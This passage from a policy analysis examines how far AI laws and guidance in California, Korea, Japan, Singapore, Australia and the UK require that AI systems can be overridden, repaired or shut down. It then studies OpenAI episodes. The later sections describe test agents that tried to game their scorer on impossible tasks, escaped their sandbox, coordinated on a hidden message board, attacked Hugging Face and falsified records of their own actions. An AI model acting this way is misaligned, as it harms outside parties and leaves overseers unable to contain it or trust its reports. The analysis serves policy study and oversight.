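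Newsom's reasons therefore have little bearing on whether it is a good idea to require that AI systems can be stopped. His point about size would not apply to the OECD clause, which covers AI systems of every kind. It is also an odd reason to impose no duty at all, because the state could have passed a law on large models and then another on small ones.

### After the veto

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and protection for whistleblowers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it.

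SB 53 dropped the requirement to be able to carry out a full shutdown. It also dropped the obligations on computing providers, the mandatory outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation.

The remaining duty concerning control is to report incidents. Developers must notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A large developer must also describe in its framework how it would respond to these incidents. Omitting shutdown from that description would be strange, but not obviously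 illegal.

No state appears to have a law in force that requires AI developers in general to be able to shut down their models. New York's RAISE Act, the other prominent state law on the most advanced models, does not take effect until January 2027. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who puts AI in control of critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or a similar one. A power company that followed NIST's advice closely would have a way to deactivate its system, but the framework's advice on deactivation is not binding.

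States have been more willing to require overrides on particular machines. A 2012 California law on self-driving cars requires an easily accessible mechanism for disengaging the automation, and lets a driver take over with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. Legislators could easily picture what would go wrong without an override, and a car has an obvious person to give the controls to. With a general-purpose model, it is harder to picture the failures and there is no obvious person to take control.

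## Korea, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom

All five governments adhere to the OECD Recommendation, Singapore as a non-member, but none appears to have taken the override clause from it. Each already had or later wrote rules or advice on the subject. Singapore's advice covers the whole clause, and the other four governments' rules or advice cover part of it. Korea is the only one of the five with a general AI law that puts detailed duties on companies, and that law does not expressly require them to be able to stop a system.

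### Korea

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first economy-wide AI law that any country has fully implemented. The EU passed its law earlier but has postponed the main duties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act binds "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that these two categories do not match the EU's providers and deployers. It is less clear whether the Act binds a company that uses AI only internally, such as a firm that buys software to sort its job applicants. Excluding such companies would be a weakness, because their staff would probably be the first to see the software go wrong.

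Article 34 deals with "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending, transport, school assessment and government decisions about public services. The bank's lending program and the council's home-care program in the earlier examples would probably both fall within these areas.

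The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists "ensuring human management and supervision of high-impact AI" among the measures that operators of these systems must take. The table sets this beside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is much more specific and even mentions a stop button. A Korean bank could claim that it supervises its lending program because a manager reads a monthly report on it.

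Cooley reads the Korean duty as requiring a mechanism for human intervention. This seems right, since a supervisor who cannot intervene can only observe. But intervening might only mean overruling a single loan decision, which a bank could allow without having any way to halt the program.

Article 32 of Korea's AI Framework Act covers the safety of the largest models. The government's draft enforcement decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations in training, the same number as in California's SB 1047, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration.

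Companies with such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. According to *Korea's New AI Law*, an article from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, they must also have a risk management system "to monitor and respond to AI-related safety incidents". The company chooses the response, which could be a fix, a restriction or a shutdown, whereas SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut the model down.

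The ministry responsible for the Act also drafted detailed notices. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes these drafts, under which a company would report to the ministry within seven days of a serious incident, within a month of discovering a new risk, and once a year regardless. The ministry might therefore learn of a dangerous model quickly, but reporting the model would not by itself stop it.

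If the ministry investigates and finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. ECIPE describes this as a power to issue suspensions, but a company can sometimes end a violation without shutting down its system. For example, a company that broke the law by failing to document its lending program could comply by writing the documents and keep the program running. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's maximum fines, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

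A Korean company has no express statutory duty to be able to stop an AI system. A regulator could reasonably read one into "supervision" for high-impact AI, but less easily into Article 32.

The OECD clause could have influenced the Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, almost eight months after ministers adopted the clause. But Korea's voluntary national AI ethics standards of December 2020 already contained a sentence closer to the clause than anything in the Act, whose binding duties are worded more vaguely. That sentence calls for efforts to give users a function for controlling an AI system's operation when an obvious error or infringement occurs.

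Park traces the Act's early direction to an EU-style model, while ECIPE argues that it does not derive from EU law. Either account can explain the oversight duty without the OECD clause, because Article 14 of the EU Act and the domestic 2020 standards both came before that clause.

The Korean Act's definition of an "AI system" closely resembles the OECD's. In CSET's translation, it covers systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real and virtual environments, with varying autonomy and adaptability. The EU uses nearly the same words, so the Korean drafters could have copied either. Even if they copied the OECD's definition, that would not show that they borrowed the override clause, which the OECD added later. The same is true of the EU's Act.

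Lawmakers have since amended the Act, apparently without changing any of this. None of the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) mentions suspending or retiring a system, although an article may cover more than its heading indicates.

### Japan

Japan made controllability a principle in its 2017 draft guidelines, and the idea remains in its AI Guidelines for Business. The economy and communications ministries published the first version of these guidelines on 19 April 2024, two weeks before OECD ministers adopted the override clause. They are voluntary and address developers, providers and businesses that use AI.

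Under the guidelines' safety principle, businesses should ensure controllability (制御可能性), so that people can control an AI system, with objective monitoring and a response where necessary. How much control is needed depends on how serious and how likely an infringement of people's rights might be, whether it comes from the way somebody uses the system or from unintended behaviour. Businesses should also plan what they will do if something compromises a system's safety, so that they can respond promptly.

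The word "unintended", like NIST's "intended use", is easier to apply than the OECD's "undesired", but it does not cover harm that a system does by design. The Japanese text also covers harm from the use of a system, however, so the tenants in the rent-setting example could still argue that it applies to them.

The passage covers overriding fairly well. It doesn't mention decommissioning or repair, though a prompt response to a failure would often include repair. A Japanese company that followed the passage carefully would have a plan for a system failure, but might not have considered what happens to customers if the system is never restored.

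Japan's ministries published the first version of their guidelines two weeks before the revised Recommendation was adopted, so that version cannot be an example of uptake. If there was any influence, it could have run the other way, since the guidelines contained a similar idea and Japan chaired the OECD ministerial meeting at which the revision was adopted. This is only a coincidence of dates and roles, though, and the OECD gave the Bletchley discussions as its reason for the change.

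The ministries have updated the guidelines several times, including with version 1.1 in March 2025. The guidelines cite the OECD's AI Principles and the Hiroshima Process as international background, but no later version is known to credit the override clause. Even a citation of the 2024 text would be weak evidence that the revision influenced the guidelines, because their first version already included controllability.

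Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, adds almost nothing on overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national plan for AI, and asks businesses to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance or advice, but the Act does not let it fine anyone or order a company to turn a system off.

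Japan's Act tells the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms. This is the most likely way for the OECD clause to enter Japanese policy, but the guidelines could instead draw on the Hiroshima code, which is also an international norm and which Japan did more to write.

Japan's approach partly reflects a preference for putting binding rules in sector-specific laws. For example, an operator of driverless vehicles on Japanese roads must have someone supervise the vehicles. As in California, legislators have found it easier to require human control over cars than over AI in general.

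### Singapore

Singapore's guidance is the most practical of the five on stopping a system, probably because it covers AI agents, which can do damage while nobody is watching. Josephine Teo, the minister who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, announced it in Davos in January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

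Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. The current version, 1.5, came out in May after comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

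The sentence closest to the override clause is about limiting the damage an agent can do. Organisations should consider "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" when they malfunction. They can also run agents in closed environments with little access to data or networks, so that a fault can't spread as far.

IMDA prefers limits that do not depend on the agent following instructions. If an agent should not use a certain tool, the organisation should block its access rather than just tell it not to use the tool. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its prompt. By the same reasoning, telling an agent to halt on request is not a reliable way to stop it unless someone can also cut off its access from outside.

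Under the framework, organisations should define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next action. These include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's work, and irreversible actions. IMDA gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action. Approving every payment would be difficult with the agent in the earlier example, which makes 40 payments a minute, because a person would have only 1.5 seconds for each.

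IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent "becomes impractical at scale". An organisation can instead require approval only for payments above a certain amount. If one payment in a hundred is that large, the approver gets a request every two and a half minutes, which is manageable, but the other 99 percent go out without human review. The organisation then depends on automatic alarms to catch mistakes in the smaller payments.

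Approvers may also stop paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that they approve everything, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could tell the difference by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue and counting how many they approve. Both measures go well beyond the override clause.

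For faults during operation, the framework has three levels of response:

- For a minor alert, a person reviews the matter at a scheduled time.
- For a serious one, the organisation may halt the agent until somebody has assessed it.
- If an agent malfunctions catastrophically or an attacker takes it over, the organisation should consider terminating it and switching to a fallback.

This improves on the OECD's "as needed" because it makes an organisation decide beforehand which alerts justify a halt. IMDA also says that if the human supervisor cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. The payments would then wait until someone came back. The delay could hurt suppliers, but their money would not go to a stranger.

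IMDA warns that a small change to one agent can have large effects on others connected to it. Rewording a prompt may need only a light review, while replacing the underlying model may need a full one. This advice clearly applies to repairs, though the word "safely" in the OECD clause may not.

The advice on retiring agents is more scattered. Organisations should keep a central register of their agents and remove identities they no longer need, since a forgotten agent may still have access to the customer database. They should also make sure employees keep the skills to do critical work by hand. IMDA worries that agents will take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn the job. A company might then be able to shut an agent down but have nobody who could do its work, such as running the payroll.

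Several case studies show companies applying parts of this. Dayos, which automates office work, lets an agent handle about 60 percent of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, on its own because these are easy to undo. An engineer must approve the next 30 percent, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10 percent. Cyber Sierra, which makes software for security questionnaires, automatically stops its agent if the answers still fail two kinds of check after three attempts.

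Companies supplied these case studies about themselves. None describes an agent that had to be stopped in live use, so the studies are evidence of what careful companies plan to do.

IMDA divides responsibilities among senior managers, product teams, security teams and users, but does not say who has the authority to take an agent offline. It also advises organisations that buy agents to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts, without mentioning a right to have the supplier stop or repair the agent. The council with the home-care program would have to think of including that right itself.

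The framework's cited sources and further reading include other Singaporean agencies, the World Economic Forum and many technology companies, but not the OECD, even though Singapore looks like the best candidate for uptake of the override clause. The framework came out more than 18 months after the clause and covers all three remedies. IMDA presents it as building on Singapore's general AI framework of 2020, which already described a person monitoring a system and being able to take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens. Singapore therefore had the idea of overriding before the OECD added its clause, and later worked out the details in response to AI agents.

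### Australia

The Australian government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, four months after the OECD's revision. The standard has ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The fifth is to "enable human control or intervention in an AI system" so that human oversight is meaningful, which means an organisation needs somebody who understands the system well enough to know when to step in.

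The Standard came late enough that it could have drawn on the clause, but it cites other sources. It is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and with the NIST framework. The NIST framework already contained advice on deactivating and decommissioning systems, so similar wording in the Standard is no reason to credit the OECD.

In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, condensed the ten guardrails into six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption. The last is "maintain human control". The guidance has a short version for organisations starting out and a longer one for those with more complex systems.

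The longer version sets out how to plan for decommissioning, which the override clause covers only with the word "safely". An organisation should decide in advance what would justify terminating a system and who would oversee the process. It should also work out whether essential services depend on the system and what its users would do without it. The hospital with the faulty scheduling program would need to answer these questions before buying the program, while it still had staff who did the scheduling by hand.

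Both documents are voluntary. When the Australian government published the Standard, it also proposed mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, including one on human control that was nearly identical to the Standard's. But in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws, so the binding version of the override duty never became a bill.

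In 2025, the Australian government issued a technical standard for its own departments that covers each stage of an AI system's life, ending with retirement. The standard has the country's most detailed instructions for turning an AI system off.

Public agencies may have the greatest need for rules on overriding and decommissioning automated systems. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from benefit recipients. It averaged people's annual income across the year, which wrongly made many of them look as if they had earned too much while on benefits. The averaging was simple arithmetic, not AI. Officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, and recipients complained early on, but the government kept relying on it until late 2019.

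The agency could already stop the scheme, so adding a mechanism for doing so would have made no difference. No official was willing to use that power, and no rule required one to. Australia's later guidance is an improvement because a written threshold for terminating a system is harder to ignore than a general ability to terminate it. The threshold would still depend on officials admitting that the system had crossed it.

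### United Kingdom

A British government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply the principles in their own fields, and did not make them law.

The white paper describes the principles as building on the OECD's, and the OECD listed them as aligned with its own. But they build on the 2019 version and, like it, contain no provision on overriding or shutting down a system.

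Among the UK's AI principles, contestability comes closest to the OECD provision on overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems. It says that people should be able, where appropriate, to contest an AI decision that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm. A tenant wrongly rejected by a letting agency's program, for example, could ask for another decision. That might change the result for one tenant, but the agency would not have to fix the program or switch it off, even if hundreds complained. British data protection law also gives people a binding right to human intervention in significant decisions made solely by a machine, but this right doesn't require the system to be fixed or switched off either.

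The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises civil servants to keep "meaningful human control" at the right stages and to understand how to manage an AI system through its lifecycle, including how to close it down securely when a project ends.

This advice covers closing a system down because a project has ended, not because the system is faulty. A department could follow it fully, with a plan for deleting data and cancelling accounts in three years' time, and still not know what to do if its chatbot started giving dangerous medical advice outside working hours. The principle of human control would help, but it is mostly about people checking outputs before anyone relies on them.

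The Playbook came out nine months after the OECD's revision, but it expands a government framework on generative AI from January 2024. That framework already contained the advice on human control and on closing systems down, so the advice cannot have come from the OECD's override clause.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the authorities suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation to drive itself. It is the nearest thing Britain has to a binding version of the clause, although it applies only to vehicles. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, 17 days after OECD ministers adopted the clause, but was not a response to it, because the government had introduced the bill in November 2023.

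Britain has no comparable law for the most capable AI models. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing them, but has not introduced a frontier AI bill. British AI companies have no general legal duty to build an off-switch.

The British government instead has a voluntary promise from companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and Korea hosted together, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks from their most advanced models. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is stricter than the override clause in one way, since it may require a company to stop before anything has gone wrong. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the promise covers the decision to proceed with a model rather than the ability to shut it down once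 it is running.

### The five countries compared

In the table, "no trace found" means that the text is not known to cite the 2024 revision or the override clause. Officials may still have had the clause in mind, but only a citation or a statement from the people involved would show that.

| Country and main text | Older than 3 May 2024? | Cites the 2024 revision or the clause? | Remedies covered | Party bound |
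|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: AI Basic Act | no (passed December 2024), but the 2020 ethics standards are | no trace found | override, by implication; repair and decommissioning not named | companies that develop AI or offer products and services with it |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | yes (first version April 2024) | no trace found | override; repair only as part of a response; decommissioning not named | none; addressed to developers, providers and business users |
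| Singapore: framework for AI agents | no (January 2026), but the 2020 framework is | no trace found | override, repair and decommissioning | none; addressed to organisations that deploy agents |
| Australia: Voluntary AI Safety Standard and Guidance for AI Adoption | no (September 2024 and October 2025) | no trace found | override and decommissioning | none; addressed to organisations that develop or deploy AI |
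| United Kingdom: 2023 principles and AI Playbook | principles yes; Playbook no (February 2025), but the advice it expands is | no trace found; the principles cite the OECD's 2019 version | override in part; decommissioning at the end of a project | none; addressed to regulators and civil servants |

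## Two episodes in which AI systems had to be corrected or stopped

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to correct one of its models in April 2025 because the model flattered people. In July 2026, the company had to shut down another model after agents running on it attacked a different company. OpenAI published detailed accounts of both episodes. No investigator seems to have measured OpenAI's conduct against the override clause, so the comparisons below are interpretation.

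### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare bad advice could have reached many of them.

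Staff watched user feedback and other signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

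Both measures were repairs in the clause's terms, since OpenAI changed the system while people kept using it. The rollback took a day, which also supports reading "safely" as covering repairs. As in the earlier example of the payments agent, noticing the fault took longer than fixing it. OpenAI could restore the old version only because it had kept it and ran every copy of the model itself.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which means scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

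OpenAI's standard tests before release had looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, though some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, trusting the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The clause's term "undesired behaviour" is awkward to apply here because the trial users approved of the behaviour, and by their wishes OpenAI had nothing to repair. The behaviour was undesired because it contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The narrow reading of the clause, in which the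 developer's wishes decide, correctly counts the behaviour as undesired, but only because OpenAI had written its wishes down. A company without such a document could have cited its users' satisfaction as a reason not to change the model.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned tests for sycophancy, trials with volunteers before some releases, and public notes on the known limitations of each update. These are sensible ways to catch the next fault earlier, but they don't help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice that weekend.

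### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and about 13 percent described work that depended on it. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Lai argues that taking away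 people's choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights, but the data show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to occur together.

GPT-4o then stayed available for another six months, but with a restriction. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This amounted to an automatic override of GPT-4o in the conversations where a flattering model could do the most damage, and was much less drastic than withdrawing it. It still angered some of the people who had fought to get GPT-4o back, because they could no longer be sure which model was answering them.

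On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that users had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

Strictly, the override clause may not cover this decision, because low demand and better successors are neither "undue harm" nor "undesired behaviour". However, OpenAI had earlier advertised GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so safety may have been part of the reason. Under the accountability principle, AI actors should manage the risks of retiring a system whatever their reason.

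The people at risk here are those who rely on the model for comfort, and continued use may also be most dangerous for them. A safe retirement would give them reasonable time to prepare, an honest explanation, a replacement they can tolerate and perhaps directions to human help. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and added settings for a friendlier or more enthusiastic style. It had done worse in August, and during the launch of GPT-5 it even had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which was unlikely to amuse users already upset about losing the model.

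The second withdrawal was completed and the first was not, but this is weak evidence that two weeks' notice is enough, because paying users had in effect been given six months to move since August, and most had done so. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu concluded that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for users, and that developers should consider users' experience when they retire a model.

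As a counterargument, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make users' attachment a safety concern. In August 2025, user pressure made OpenAI reverse a withdrawal within days. A company might find it hard to switch off a dangerous but well-loved model for the same reason. But it would be self-serving for a developer to treat every objection as a symptom of attachment, because some of the protesters had built their work around the product.

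OpenAI also did not decommission GPT-4o completely. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the retired models remain available through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI did remove one version from the API, the one that tracked the version in ChatGPT. A company that decommissions a system because it is harmful would need to end all access to it, but OpenAI ended access only through ChatGPT, the route most people used, and left other versions available through the API.

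### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it failed to do either.

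The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), written by METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The report attributes roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

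Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still joined it, while others refused.

The episode meets both of the clause's conditions, since the agents harmed an outside company and did things their developer did not want. The second condition was met much earlier. In late May, before any known damage to Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The clause calls for the means to stop a system at that point but does not oblige anyone to use them.

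The table lists each action, who took it, and which of the clause's remedies it corresponds to. The account of who did what comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | none |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test run is not required | none |
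| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, rebuilds it and resumes cybersecurity tests | override, briefly; repair of the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops the activity on its own systems | none by OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it | none |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the attack and begins containment | override |
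| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the prototype and related models and locks away their weights | decommissioning, if it is permanent |
| By 26 August | OpenAI pauses some training and extends its monitoring and alignment training | override of training; repair |

The attack had died down before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face had expelled the agents from its systems, and many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. On 17 July, a day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were involved, and told the public the next day.

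### Noticing the agents and deciding to stop them

OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it decided to, but the alert came only on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. By the early hours of 20 July, staff were shutting down the tests and removing accounts the agents had created.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as showing that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, on-call staff knew that a test was causing the strange activity and still let it run. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know how significant the message board was, although another team in the company had seen an agent using it six weeks earlier. An off-switch would have made no difference on either date, because the people who could have used it did not think they needed to.

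The restart on 7 July probably mattered more than the decision not to stop on 27 June. The attack came from tests launched after the restart, so ending the June run would have prevented it only if OpenAI had also kept the tests suspended until it understood what the agents had been doing. Instead, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and resumed within two days, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. Under the OECD's guidance, a suspended model should meet a high bar before it returns. To meet that bar, OpenAI would have needed to ask why the agents were behaving this way as well as how they had got in.

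CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but generous, since OpenAI knew what to look for when it improved its monitoring. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7 percent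 of the transcripts it evaluated. These were all small tests, but monitoring would be less useful if agents falsified records on a larger scale.

The most important change is that responders who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which the OECD's guidance leaves open.

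OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so even with this rule, a pause could come an hour after the first sign. At the average rate calculated from METR's figures, the agents would have exchanged nearly 600 messages and files in that hour. OpenAI ultimately wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. This would fit the adopted clause but would be harder to reconcile with the OECD's background note, which mentions human interaction.

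Shutting down the prototype took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself on 25 July and found another version still running on 29 July. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests it had no reliable way to do this in July. OpenAI (2026) describes the prototype as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers, but the company kept the weights and could in principle bring the model back.

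GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers. OpenAI justified this by saying that its products include safeguards missing from the test, and that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model. If that is right, the model was dangerous in one system and much less so in another. The clause is about AI systems, so it allows a company to retire the first system and keep the second. But the evidence for this difference comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its response.

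OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. This went beyond the clause, because the pause covered models that had not attacked anyone. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work, which it said set its research back significantly.

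### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could cut off access to the prototype because every copy was on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up this option, as participants at the Bletchley summit had pointed out.

Hugging Face used such an open-weight model to investigate the attack. It needed an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including the attackers' commands. The commercial services it tried first blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This kept the stolen passwords on its own systems and meant that no outside company could cut off the analysis halfway.

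The same independence would be a problem if GLM-5.2 turned out to have a dangerous fault. Z.ai could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it could not change or disable Hugging Face's copy, or a criminal's. California's SB 1047 exempted such copies for this reason. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of open models, "you can't roll these things back." The operator of a copy can still choose to roll it back if it has kept an earlier version. The people who protested against losing GPT-4o would have been better off with an open model, because nobody could have taken it from them.

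OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match its agents' capabilities soon. It has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells access to closed models. But if it is right, the next attack of this kind may come from agents that no single developer can shut down.

One reply is staged release, in which a developer publishes a model gradually and watches for problems before going further. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. A developer can also offer a model only through its own service for a few months, so that it can correct mistakes before it publishes the weights and staging no longer helps. Staged release would probably have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o, since a weekend of ordinary use was enough to expose it. It might not have revealed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which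 emerged among many agents with impossible tasks and few safeguards, conditions that ordinary customers seldom create.

After a model is published, the companies that host it have more power over it than its developer does. Hugging Face can require people to ask for access to a model, or remove it from the site. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an online forum notorious for racist abuse, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, which may prevent a good deal of harm. Cloud companies can also refuse to run a dangerous model for their customers. Neither measure affects someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

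## How far the clause reaches towards controllability and alignment

The override clause asks for a way to stop or correct an AI system. That is only part of what it takes to keep a system under control, which depends on four conditions:

1. A means of stopping or correcting the system exists.
2. People notice that something is wrong and act in time.
3. The system does not work against being stopped or corrected.
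4. The system pursues what people intend.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The Uber test car had a working brake and did not prevent its use, but the safety driver was not watching the road. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July 2026 but noticed them too late. The first three conditions make up controllability, and the fourth is alignment.

### What the text covers

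The clause explicitly addresses only one of the four conditions, the existence of a stopping mechanism.

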